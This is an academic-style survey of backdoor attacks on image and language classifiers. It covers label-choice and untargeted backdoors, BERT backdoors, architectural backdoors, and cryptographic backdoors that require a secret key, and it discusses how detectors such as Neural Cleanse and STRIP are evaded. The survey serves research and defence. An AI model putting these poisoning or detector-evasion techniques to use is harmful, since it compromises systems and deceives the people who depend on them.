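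A further experiment tested whether poisoning one class helps the attack on another. Schneider and colleagues set aside 100 of the 1,000 classes, gave each a single poisoned image, and added more and more poisoned images to the other 900. The attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to more than 70%. With separate triggers, it didn't rise. A defender who checks only the images of a sensitive class, such as stop signs, would therefore leave that class exposed to poison in other classes.

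The attack weakened on larger datasets. With 12,000 poisoned images, it reached 99.7% success on 2,000 classes, 91.8% on 4,000, and 47.3% on 6,000, which is still thousands of times better than guessing. Separate triggers did slightly better on 2,000 classes but fell to chance on 4,000. The abstract describes controlling models with up to 6,000 classes, which is accurate only if control means getting the requested label about half the time.

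### Invisible triggers and honest labels

The black and white grids are easy to see. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, keep the idea of the 30-bit codes, though theirs are somewhat longer, and replace the grids with faint noise. They treat the classes as points in a graph and link those with similar codes. A graph convolutional network, which combines information from linked points, then produces one noise pattern for each class. It is trained to keep the patterns below a limit on visible distortion and to make them push a public, unaltered classifier towards the right target class. As in the attack by Schneider and colleagues, the attacker has access to the training images, their labels and a public model.

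The abstract's success rate of up to 91.3% and poisoning rate as low as 0.16% come from different experiments. At a poisoning rate of 0.16%, the attack succeeded 72.0% of the time on the network used for most of the tests and 79.4% on a larger one. The 91.3% success rate came at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. Lin and colleagues compare their method with the blended version of the older attack, which succeeded only 0.4% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate. The visible grid had reached 80.1% at that rate, so the new method's main advantage is invisibility, and it gives the attacker somewhat less control.

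With 0.62% of the data poisoned, removing all the links between classes cut the attack's success rate from 91.3% to 15.1%. Adding too many links lowered it to 77.6%, because patterns for dissimilar classes began to interfere with each other. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate. Too few of the dataset's ten classes are similar enough for their triggers to reinforce one another, so this kind of control takes less poisoning with a thousand labels than with ten. Success also varied by class. In one ImageNet test, the attack worked at least 95% of the time for 643 classes but less than half the time for 45. When the victim's model was a vision transformer, a different architecture from the public classifier, success at the lowest poisoning rate was 5.1%.

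SFIBA, a 2025 attack by Yin and colleagues, needs no public model. Like some earlier attacks, it uses the trigger's position to select the target label. Each class gets its own small block of the image in one of the three colour channels, and the attacker hides a faint pattern there. With 2.5% to 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on datasets with up to 100 classes. But the number of available positions limits the number of labels. The block size used for ImageNet pictures allows only 300, too few for all 1,000 classes.

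The poisoning attacks described so far all rely on false labels. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker pick any target label without changing the labels in the training data. Each class's trigger is added only to images that already belong to that class. Because a model is less likely to learn a trigger from correctly labelled images, the attacker trains a generator to produce noise that has the features of the class and is strong enough to outweigh the image's real content. In one version, the generator is trained on images from other classes until its noise moves them into the target class. With 0.4% of the data poisoned, this version succeeded more than 99% of the time on every dataset, including on models whose architecture differed from the one used to train the generator.

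Noise that strong might fool even a model with no backdoor, so the poisoning might not account for all of the attack's success. Yin and colleagues tested this with triggers for a 100-class dataset. On two clean models, the triggers produced the requested label 29.7% and 27.3% of the time, compared with the 1% expected by chance. On poisoned models of the same two types, they did so more than 99% of the time, so most of the attacker's control came from the backdoor.

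### Control and access

The two 2025 papers share a first author and a set of comparison runs, so several attacks can be compared. All figures below are for the same type of network and ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Data poisoned | Targeted success over all labels | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-N | Images and labels | 20% | 11.6% | 6.0 points |
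| Marksman | The whole training process | 10% | 99.9% | 7.2 points |
| Universal Backdoor Attacks | Images and labels, with a public model as a guide | 0.62% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |
| SFIBA | Images and labels | 2.5% | 99.2% | 1.5 points |
| FFCBA, version for unknown models | Images only, with the attacker's own model as a guide | 0.4% | 99.4% | 1.3 points |

Marksman's loss of 7.2 points is far larger than any loss Doan and colleagues found on their own datasets. The designers of two competing attacks ran these comparisons, so the figure may partly reflect how they configured Marksman.

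The *SFIBA* paper also disagrees with Schneider and colleagues about access, describing the universal attack as requiring precise knowledge of the victim's model. That description fits the main ImageNet experiment, in which the public classifier and the victim had the same architecture, but not the experiments on larger datasets, where Schneider and colleagues took the codes from a vision transformer and attacked a convolutional network.

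In 2022, an attacker seemed to need control of the training to be able to choose any label on a dataset with hundreds of classes. The later attacks reach about the same success by poisoning the training data alone, so the earlier need for more access was largely due to the techniques used. The attacker still needs a way to make the triggers distinct, either by using a model similar enough to the victim's or by putting the triggers in separate places in the image.

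A backdoor that lets the attacker pick any label is also harder to detect with defences that look for a single suspicious target. Neural Cleanse failed to detect Marksman, SFIBA and FFCBA, as well as the attacks by Wang and colleagues that use several fixed targets. Such backdoors are hard to remove too. Schneider and colleagues estimate that to erase their backdoor completely by retraining, a defender would need about 40% of the clean ImageNet training data, which is more than half a million checked images.

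Defences that examine the data instead of the labels may do better. MTAttack, a 2026 attack on models that learn to match pictures with captions, optimises several triggers together so that each keeps its own target. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) presents a detector that looks for unusual relations between pictures and captions in the training set. It scored 0.987 at separating MTAttack's poisoned pairs from clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Making the triggers more distinct helped the attacker choose between targets, but each target's poisoned pairs still had their own recognisable pattern.

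## Backdoors that leave the attacker without a choice of label

Being able to choose the label helps an attacker, but it is a drawback for someone who installs a backdoor for a legitimate reason, such as protecting a dataset. The owner of a public dataset may allow research but forbid commercial use, and then needs a way to find out whether a company has trained a model on the data anyway. If the owner poisons some of the images before release, models trained on the dataset will have a backdoor, and the owner can check a suspect model by testing it on images that contain the trigger. But with an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor, anyone who learns the trigger can make all of those models return the target label, including the ones trained by researchers who followed the owner's terms.

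### A watermark without a target

Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* to mark datasets with a backdoor that causes errors without favouring any label. In their simplest version, the owner stamps a black-and-white square on a tenth of the training images and relabels each stamped image at random from all $K$ classes. They wrote that all existing backdoor attacks were targeted, although Gu and colleagues had trained a traffic sign network on random wrong labels five years earlier.

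Their main contribution was a way to measure how unpredictable the errors are. For each true class $j$, let $P^{(j)}_i$ be the share of its triggered images that the model labels as $i$. The prediction dispersibility is the average entropy of these distributions:

$$D_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{N_j}{N}\, H\big(P^{(j)}\big), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i \log P_i$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of test images in class $j$, and $N$ is the total. The entropy $H$ is zero if every image in a class gets the same label, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, if the images spread evenly over all the labels.

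Grouping the images by true class matters because a network that moves every class to the next one uses all the labels equally often, so its errors look well spread in total. Its dispersibility is zero because the true class determines the output. But dispersibility measures only how predictable the output is, so it is zero for any constant output, whether or not the attacker chose it.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Sleeper Agent is an earlier attack that targets one label without falsifying any training labels. The last column shows how many equally likely labels would give the same entropy, assuming natural logarithms, which fit the reported values.

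| Method | Labels on the poisoned images | Success rate | Dispersibility | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One false label | 100% | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| WaNet | One false label | 95.5% | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Watermark, random labels | Random | 92.3% | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | 70.6% | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Watermark, correct labels | Correct | 89.8% | 1.26 | 3.5 |

With random labels, the errors were almost as spread out as ten classes allow. The model classified 90.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.5% for a clean model. On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 82% and the dispersibility was 2.72, equivalent to spreading the errors evenly over about 15 of the 50 labels. The ImageNet success rates are all multiples of 2%, so they are probably imprecise figures based on only the 50 test images of a single class.

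The version with correct labels is harder for a suspicious user to spot. It makes faint changes to the training images, chosen so that training on them makes the model wrong and uncertain when the visible trigger appears. Its dispersibility was only slightly higher than that of Sleeper Agent, which aims at a single label. Li and colleagues explain that targeted attacks with correct labels often fail to produce the target label, which also raises dispersibility. A high dispersibility can therefore mean that the attacker wanted scattered errors or that a targeted attack partly failed. The correct-label version's results also varied noticeably between training runs, and the reported figures have no error bars.

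Unpredictability trades off slightly against the attack's success rate. If the outputs are spread evenly over all $K$ labels, the untargeted success rate is $(K-1)/K$. For the attack to succeed every time, the model must never return the correct label, which limits the entropy of its outputs to $\log(K-1)$.

To test a suspicious model, the dataset's owner compares the probability the model gives the correct label with and without the trigger. A statistical test then checks whether the trigger lowers that probability by more than a fixed margin, which was 0.25 in the experiments. Using 100 CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found that the trigger lowered the probability by 0.76 on average in a model trained on the randomly labelled watermark, and by 0.002 in a clean model. The test doesn't depend on which wrong label appears, so the owner doesn't need to choose one. In the version with correct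 labels, a different trigger that should have had no effect lowered the probability by 0.19, which is close to the 0.25 margin.

Li and colleagues call the watermark harmless because nobody can use it to choose what the model predicts. But anyone who knows the trigger can still make a marked model fail on about nine images in ten, which is dangerous if the images show stop signs. The version with correct labels also leaves the model's output partly predictable. With a dispersibility of 1.26, someone who knows the true class and the most common output for that class would guess the model's answer correctly at least 28% of the time.

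### Keeping the errors spread out

An attacker who controls the training can cause errors without random labels by changing the loss to reward the network for avoiding the correct label on triggered images. Wu and Zhang tested an earlier attack that did this and found that it had effectively become a targeted attack. Of 1,000 triggered images from one class, 890 received the same wrong label. The loss rewarded any error, and the easiest one for the network to learn was to move the images to the nearest other class. Universal perturbations also tend to produce dominant labels, so the wrong labels may well be predictable even when the attacker doesn't choose them.

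Wu and Zhang argue that a purely untargeted backdoor is "self-weakening", since backdoors owe much of their power to having a target. Their own attack, CUBA, is a compromise in which the attacker chooses a set of labels $S$ and the network spreads triggered images across it. The core of the loss for a triggered image is

$$L = -\sum_{t \in S} \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to label $t$. Because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, raising one eventually means lowering another, and the sum is smallest when every label in $S$ has the same probability. The correct label isn't in $S$, so its probability should fall to zero. Wu and Zhang also limit the overall size of the network's scores, because networks otherwise become very confident about triggered images and settle on one label.

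They tested a full-range version, in which $S$ contains every wrong label, and narrow-range versions with five or two labels near the true class. On CIFAR-10, all three succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point. The narrow versions count as successful when the model outputs any label in $S$, so an attacker who wants a particular one of two permitted labels should get it about half the time.

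Wu and Zhang measure the spread with a score based on how far each label's share of the outputs is from an equal share. A perfectly even spread scores 100%. The minimum, when every output has the same label, is 70% with ten labels and 50% with two. The full-range attack's 92.7% on CIFAR-10 is therefore less impressive than it looks, while the two-label version's 98.4% corresponds to a split of about 52 to 48. The formula also pools images from all the true classes, so a network that moved every class to the next one would get a perfect score, even though its outputs would be completely predictable and its dispersibility would be zero.

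"Random" describes the pattern of labels across many images, since a trained network normally gives the same image the same label every time. CUBA's attacker trains the model and can keep a copy, so they can test triggered images privately and use only the ones that get the label they want. If the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong labels, about one triggered image in nine will get that label. This selection works less well for a physical object, because each photograph of it is a slightly different input.

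Scattered errors benefit the attacker mainly because they are harder to detect. A defence called STRIP blends each input with other images and flags the input if the output hardly changes, which is what happens when a trigger forces one label. With CUBA, the outputs for triggered images varied at least as much as those for clean images, so STRIP couldn't separate them. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a single target label, also did not detect the backdoor.

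The evidence that CUBA resists removal is less clear. After removing 90% of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, Wu and Zhang reported 25.3% accuracy on clean images and a 17.5% attack success rate. They define success for the full-range attack as any wrong label. By that definition, the pruned network would have classified more than 80% of triggered images correctly, but only a quarter of clean ones. A trigger seems unlikely to improve accuracy that much, so they may have counted success differently in this test.

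### Relabelling to the next class or at random

BadBone, an attack by Yang and colleagues, shows how much the choice of wrong labels can matter. The attacker publishes a backbone, a large image model that others adapt to their own tasks. The victim keeps the backbone's weights fixed and learns a "visual prompt", a border of pixels that is added to each image to make the model perform the new task. The backdoor activates only when an image has both the prompt and the trigger.

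For the untargeted version, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of relabelling the triggered training images. "Next" relabelling gives each image the label of the following class, while "random" relabelling gives it a randomly chosen wrong label. The adapted model misclassified 92.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with next relabelling and 65.1% with random relabelling.

A clean backbone adapted in the same way misclassified 50.9% of the triggered images, so random relabelling added only 14 percentage points to the victim's error rate on those images. This difference understates the trigger's effect, because the clean backbone got only 54% of clean images right, whereas the randomly relabelled backbone had learned from the attacker's CIFAR-10 images and got 82% right. In the backdoored model, the trigger raised the error rate from 18% to 65%.

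Relabelling each image with the next class probably works better than using random labels because it gives the network a consistent rule to learn, while random labels give similar images conflicting labels. Random labels can still work well with enough training. Li and colleagues also poisoned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and their model misclassified 92% of triggered images after 200 passes through the data, whereas Yang and colleagues adjusted an existing model for only 20 passes.

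Next relabelling is also a fixed mapping, so its outputs are predictable and the attacker keeps some control. Yang and colleagues used it for all their main untargeted results, which range from 92% to 98% misclassification. Those results show that the trigger reliably causes errors, but they are weak evidence about backdoors that leave the attacker no choice of label.

### When the victim's training decides the label

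BadBone's attacker knows the victim's task and recommends which of the backbone's outputs should stand for which label. An attacker who publishes a general-purpose language model usually has neither advantage. One company may download the model to filter spam and another to sort news articles, so the labels may not exist yet when the attacker installs the backdoor.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) ties the trigger to an internal representation instead of a label. Language models such as BERT turn each part of a text into a list of numbers, and classifiers built on BERT usually use only the list for a special marker at the start of the text. The attacker chooses a fixed list $V$ and trains the model to produce it for this marker whenever the text contains the trigger, which can be a rare word or the title of a book. The attacker also trains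 the model to match the representations of an unaltered copy on clean text, so it continues to work normally there.

The victim then adds a final layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, and trains the whole model on their own labelled texts. This step is called fine-tuning. If the link between trigger and representation survives, the scores for every triggered text are approximately

$$WV + b$$

and the label with the highest score wins. Different triggered texts therefore tend to get the same label. The attacker can't know in advance which label it will be, because $W$ and $b$ depend on the victim's data, the random values at the start of training, and the course of the training itself.

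Shen and colleagues give the attacker some choice of label by installing several triggers, each with its own representation. For two labels, they use $V$ for one trigger and $-V$ for the other. The scores for the second trigger are $-WV + b$, so if the biases are small, the label that scored highest with the first trigger scores lowest with the second. For more labels, they spread the representations as evenly as possible, hoping that each will fall in a different label's region.

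They repeated the procedure ten times and counted how many of the victim's labels at least one trigger could produce. Eight evenly spread triggers produced an average of 95% of the labels in a news dataset with four topics, and 68% in a dataset with nine classes. Eight triggers can produce at most eight labels, so the highest possible figure for nine classes was 89%. With 16 triggers, the average rose to 82%, but the attacker still couldn't choose which labels would be missing.

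Coverage also doesn't measure how reliably a trigger works. Shen and colleagues measured this by counting how many times they had to insert a trigger before the label changed. For a set of nine rare words, the average was 2.4 insertions in Amazon reviews and 1.9 in tweets. Repeating a rare word may change even a clean model's prediction, so some of the label changes may not be due to the backdoor.

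### Finding the label by probing

The attacker cannot choose or predict a trigger's label in advance, but can learn it by testing the trigger once the victim's model is in use. If the model filters spam, for example, the attacker can send messages containing each trigger to their own account, see which ones get through, and use those triggers in future messages. If different triggers produce different labels, the attacker can then choose a label by choosing its trigger. The attacker must be able to query the model and see its answers, and may have to repeat the tests if the victim retrains it.

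Researchers can overstate the success of this kind of attack by using too much information from the test. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, which introduced the OpenBackdoor toolkit, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) object to working out the target labels from the whole test set, because an attacker may not be able to submit the same text repeatedly and so wouldn't have that knowledge in practice. They also object to reporting only the best trigger, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which trigger will work best.

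NeuBA, a similar attack on language models, illustrates the problem with reporting only the best trigger. Shen and colleagues tested a published NeuBA model with six mathematical symbols as triggers. The best succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average was 31.0% and the worst was 6.5%. With the same symbols, their own attack averaged 78.3% and ranged from 59.8% to 98.7%.

Despite this objection, an attacker can still learn a trigger's usual label by testing it on a few messages. An experiment can reproduce this by using some texts to find the label and different texts to measure success. The attacks may still fail on some tasks. When Cui and colleagues inserted three triggers into each text, the attack by Shen and colleagues succeeded 90.7% of the time on short film reviews but only 14.0% on news articles with four topics. Shen and colleagues had reached 95% of the labels on the same news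 collection, so an attack that can produce a label may not produce it reliably.

*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the attacker doesn't even choose the representation that the trigger produces. BERT learns language by filling in missing words. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training sentences and replaces the correct answers with random words, so the model learns to produce a bad representation when the trigger is present. Replacing the answers with their antonyms instead had almost no effect on later tasks, probably because a word and its opposite often fit the same sentence. "The film was good" and "the film was bad" are equally normal, so the model could learn the substitution and still represent the context well.

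Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model for ten language tasks and measured how much the trigger reduced performance. Accuracy fell from 92.2% to 51.3% on film reviews with two possible labels, and from 83.9% to 33.0% on a task with three. Both results are close to chance, but a model can score at chance either by guessing or by always giving the same answer.

Their F1 scores help to distinguish these possibilities. One task asks whether two sentences have the same meaning, and F1 measures how well the model finds the matching pairs. With the trigger, accuracy fell to 31.6% and F1 fell to zero, so the model didn't identify a single matching pair. Since about 32% of the pairs in that dataset don't match, it must have answered "different" nearly every time. An attacker who wanted to pass off two different sentences as equivalent would have got the opposite result. On a similar task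 with pairs of questions, accuracy was 54.3% and F1 was 61.7%, a combination that no constant answer can produce. The same backdoor can therefore cause nearly constant output on one task and mixed outputs on another, depending on how the victim's training leads the model to classify the damaged representation.

### Backdoors in the architecture

A cautious victim may discard the attacker's weights and train the same network design from scratch on trusted data, which removes any backdoor stored in the weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that a backdoor can survive this retraining if the attacker builds the trigger detector into the design.

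An extra connection carries the original image past the network's learned layers to a detector with no trainable weights. For most images, the detector's output is close to zero and the network works normally. When the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard, the detector produces a very large signal, which the network adds to the values going into its final layers. The signal overwhelms the information about the image, and the network makes a mistake. Such a detector could also check for a secret key, so that only the key's holder can activate the backdoor.

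The detector has to bypass the trainable layers because those layers might otherwise learn to cancel its signal. It also has to respond rarely to ordinary images. If it responded often during training, the errors would raise the loss, and the network would adjust its other weights to compensate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also searched automatically for backdoored designs, but the backdoors they found had little effect and disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning.

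They compared the architectural backdoor with *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, using the same checkerboard as the trigger:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models and reported the one with the largest relative drop in accuracy, as long as it got at least 75% of clean images right. The figures therefore show the best result an attacker could select, and a typical model may show a smaller drop.

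The two backdoors have almost identical triggered accuracy, but only the *BadNets* attacker can choose the label, and does so when poisoning the data. The targeted success rate would have shown this difference.

The architectural backdoor's advantage is that it can survive further training by the victim. Bober-Irizar and colleagues took models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The *BadNets* backdoor gradually faded, and a backdoor made by editing the weights directly disappeared after one pass through the data, but the architectural backdoor remained. During fine-tuning it gave all triggered images the same label, though that label occasionally changed as the weights did. The researchers also retrained the network from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. In the sample results, it identified every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith,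 a label nobody had chosen.

The attacker can't choose the label because, before training, every output is connected to the rest of the network in the same way, so swapping two labels would leave the architecture unchanged. The outputs for "stop sign" and "speed limit" differ only in their trained weights, which come from the victim. The backdoor survives retraining because it doesn't depend on those weights, but this also means it can't use them to target a particular label.

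Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that, to target a specific class, an attacker needs either asymmetric components, which connect differently to different outputs, or logic that handles several triggers. An asymmetric design could, for example, always raise the score of the third output. The attacker would still be choosing only the output's position, so if the victim retrains the network for a new task, the attacker also has to know or guess which label the victim assigns to that position.

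Later work includes targeted versions. In their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) note that architectural backdoors can be targeted or untargeted, and that most of the literature now concerns targeted misclassification. One of their diagrams, adapted from Bober-Irizar and colleagues, shows a hidden branch that forces an output of the attacker's choice, which the original design could not do.

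The survey also describes an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor had a 96.2% attack success rate after complete retraining on ImageNet, compared with less than 2% for *BadNets*. This is strong evidence that the backdoor survives retraining. The survey doesn't specify whether success meant producing a label the attacker chose or causing any error, so the figure alone isn't enough to determine how much control the attacker kept.

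Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that defenders inspect architectures for unusual components and connections from the input to the output. A network without asymmetric parts would at least limit the attacker to causing errors without choosing the label. But inspection may not be reliable. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added backdoor in a network's design.

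An attacker who changes the architecture after training has a much easier task than one who publishes only an untrained design, because the outputs already have fixed meanings. With an untrained design, the victim decides what each output will mean. The survey describes backdoors that attackers can add when software converts or compiles a finished model for use. The small network that Tang and colleagues attached to a finished classifier could produce any label the attacker chose.

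## Is a backdoor without a choice of label just an evasion attack?

A sceptic can argue that an uncontrollable backdoor is a bad bargain:

1. An uncontrollable backdoor only causes errors.
2. An untargeted evasion attack also causes errors, and the attacker never has to touch the model.
3. A targeted evasion attack can even produce a label the attacker chose.
4. A backdoor attacker has to interfere with the data, the training or the model, and usually has to change the input later as well.

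The backdoor attacker therefore needs more control over training than the evasion attacker but achieves less. Wu and Zhang make a similar point when they call purely untargeted backdoors "self-weakening". In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) expect newcomers to raise this objection because backdoors and universal perturbations look alike and only backdoors require some control over training.

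Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, apply the argument even to backdoors that let the attacker choose the label. They write that the backdoor literature mostly doesn't acknowledge its close link to universal perturbations. A universal perturbation can push inputs towards a chosen label in an unmodified model. A backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels has the same effect, but the attacker must change the model first, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a "strictly inferior threat model". If that is a fair criticism of controllable backdoors, it is a stronger criticism of uncontrollable ones.

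Their own attack hides in the code that computes the loss during training. They call it blind because the attacker sees neither the training data nor the finished model. Their comparison, slightly shortened, follows.

| | Evasion, one input at a time | Universal perturbation | Poisoned data or altered model | Blind code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Queries to the model | Queries to the model | Changing the data or model | Changing the code |
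| Attack changes the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the input at the time of use | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Pattern both small and universal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complex behaviour | Limited | No | No | Yes |

A footnote to the first column adds that an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label appears may not need any access to the model. This is the same attacker who would otherwise settle for an uncontrollable backdoor.

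Sceptics are mostly right that a backdoor without a choice of label offers nothing beyond an evasion attack when the model is ordinary and the attacker can edit its inputs freely. Any advantage of the backdoor then has to come from something other than the label, such as when the attacker does the work, what the trigger looks like, or who else can use it.

### Preparing the attack in advance

The usual reply is that a backdoor attacker already knows the trigger. The survey by Li and colleagues points out that an evasion attacker has to query the model many times, or use its gradients, to compute a change, which often takes too long for a real-time attack. A backdoor attacker adds a pattern they picked before the model went into use. For example, they can put a sticker on a road sign beforehand instead of running a long search while a car drives past.

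This distinguishes backdoors from PGD but not from universal perturbations, which the attacker also computes in advance and can reuse like a trigger. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a pattern computed for one network can also work on others, so the attacker may not even need the target model. An evasion attacker with such a pattern needs no queries or search at the time of use. Gao and colleagues observed that triggers are still usually more reliable, which matters most to an attacker with only one attempt.

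Li and colleagues also argue that the two attacks have different causes. Adversarial examples exploit differences between how models and people respond to an image, whereas backdoors exploit a network's ability to learn extra associations. This difference matters to a defender deciding what to repair, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, who is comparing what each attack requires and what the attacker gains from it.

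Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, dispute the claim that a backdoor attack requires more of the attacker than evasion does. Developers often collect training data from the public, and contributing malicious data should be easier than stealing a model, which Xiang and colleagues say evasion requires. But they also note that an evasion attacker can use a substitute model instead, so their argument holds only where good substitutes are scarce. Substitutes are probably easy to train for traffic signs and much harder to get for a bank's private fraud detector.

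### Triggers that evasion can't match

A better reply to the sceptic is that a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this freedom to give an ImageNet model a backdoor that a single pixel activates. They know of no comparably small universal perturbation.

The trigger can also be an ordinary object. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, the attacker targets a pet breed classifier by adding a tennis ball to photographs of chihuahuas and labeling them as Abyssinian cats. A tennis ball next to a dog doesn't look like an attack. An evasion attacker can also put a printed patch in the scene, but the model's weaknesses determine the patch's pattern, so it is likely to look strange.

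Using an ordinary object as a trigger restricts which images the attacker can use. A bird in the sky, for example, is inconspicuous in a landscape but not in an underwater scene. The attack can also depend on the object's exact position. When Xiang and colleagues always put the object in the same corner of the training images, moving it by a single row or column of pixels at test time severely weakened the attack. A real object will almost never appear at exactly the same pixels, so an attacker who plans to use one has to vary its position during training.

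Some backdoors don't require the attacker to change the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call them semantic backdoors, because the trigger already occurs in ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a backdoored model classifies every film review that contains a certain name as positive. Reviewers who mention the name activate the backdoor without knowing it.

The sceptical argument doesn't account well for attackers who can't reach the input, since they can't carry out an evasion attack. A backdoor that made a traffic camera fail on cars of one rare colour would be useful to someone who never goes near the camera, even if they couldn't choose which wrong label it gave. They could instead look for things that already confuse an unaltered model, but would have to accept whatever they found. The backdoor's trigger also has to be rare, because a common one would conflict with the model's normal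 task too often and reduce the model's accuracy.

### Adding a weakness to a robust model

A backdoor that only causes errors adds little for an attacker if the model already has many adversarial examples. It is more useful against a model that resists evasion.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov produced something close to this while trying to defeat Neural Cleanse. As Neural Cleanse does, they repeatedly computed a small pattern that pushed images into the backdoor's target label. They then trained the model to give the correct label when that pattern was present. Neural Cleanse ended up needing a larger pattern for the backdoored model than for a clean one. The real trigger still worked on 99.94% of images, and accuracy on the normal task fell by 0.9 percentage points. The backdoored model was therefore harder to fool than a clean one with one kind of evasion attack, except for someone who knew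 the trigger. This backdoor had a target label, but the method doesn't depend on having one.

Defending against evasion may even help the backdoor attacker. The survey by Li and colleagues cites experiments suggesting that adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, can increase the risk from backdoors.

A certified defence can stop both attacks because it proves that no change below a certain size, whether a trigger or an adversarial perturbation, will alter the model's output. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that it doesn't protect against semantic triggers or physical objects, which aren't small changes to an image.

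### A backdoor with a secret key

Anyone who discovers an ordinary trigger can use it. If yellow squares make a network misread stop signs, for example, anyone who notices this can stick one on a sign. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) uses cryptography to build backdoors that require a secret key. This is the most serious attempt to give a backdoor attacker an ability that evasion attacks don't.

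In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor and secretly sells customers instructions for changing a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount, to guarantee approval.

Formally, the backdoor consists of two algorithms. *Backdoor* trains the model and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key $bk$. *Activate* takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a slightly different input $x'$. In the version for classification, the model has two possible outputs, $-1$ and $+1$, and the algorithms must satisfy

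$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest change allowed. The attacker can flip the answer but doesn't tell *Activate* which answer they want.

In the version for regression, the model's output can be any number from $-1$ to $+1$. The attacker gives *Activate* a requested value $\hat y$ as well as the input and the key, and the output must come within $\beta$ of it:

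$$|\tilde h(x') - \hat y| \le \beta$$

The attacker now chooses the value, but $\hat y$ can only be $-1$ or $+1$, so they can't request an output such as 0.3.

In a two-class model, an uncontrollable backdoor is controllable for anyone who knows the model's normal output, because changing the output always gives the other label. For example, an attacker who wants a loan approved can first run the original application through a copy of the model, which the key can include. If the model approves the loan, the attacker leaves the application alone, and otherwise they use the backdoor to flip the answer. With ten classes, an output that differs from the normal one could be any of nine labels, so a guarantee that the output will change doesn't let the attacker choose among them.

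The backdoor also flips the model's answer whether or not that answer is correct. If the model misclassified the original input, activating the backdoor corrects the mistake.

### How the key works

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The backdoored model treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model returns the output specified in the message. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The model contains only the public key, so even someone who knows how the backdoor works can't forge a signature. If signatures are $n$ bits long, the attacker has to change at most $n+1$ bits of the input, including one that specifies the output.

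This construction works with any model whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature. It relies on one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm that only queries the model can detect the backdoor. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. But someone who can inspect the network may find the part that checks signatures.

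Non-replicability means that seeing examples of the backdoor in use gives outsiders no extra help in finding adversarial examples. If the model has ordinary weaknesses, an outsider can still make it fail by ignoring the backdoor and running PGD. The key gives its owner exclusive power over the model's errors only if the model is otherwise robust, so the argument from secrecy depends on the argument from robustness.

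The second construction can withstand a full inspection of the weights, but applies to a much narrower kind of model. In random Fourier features, an existing learning method, the network's first layer consists of random weights that training never changes. The network passes the results through cosines and learns only how to combine them:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

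The attacker follows the training procedure but replaces the random weights $g_i$ with weights that only look random. These weights have a hidden regularity that makes every cosine change sign when the secret key is added to any input. Their sum then changes sign too, which flips the answer. Detecting the regularity would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and much of modern cryptography relies on that belief.

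Goldwasser and colleagues show that this limits how well models can be certified as robust. An efficient test can't distinguish robust models of this type from backdoored ones in which every input has an adversarial example, so it must either approve both or reject both.

The second construction lacks the secrecy of the first because the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input. Anyone who gets an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

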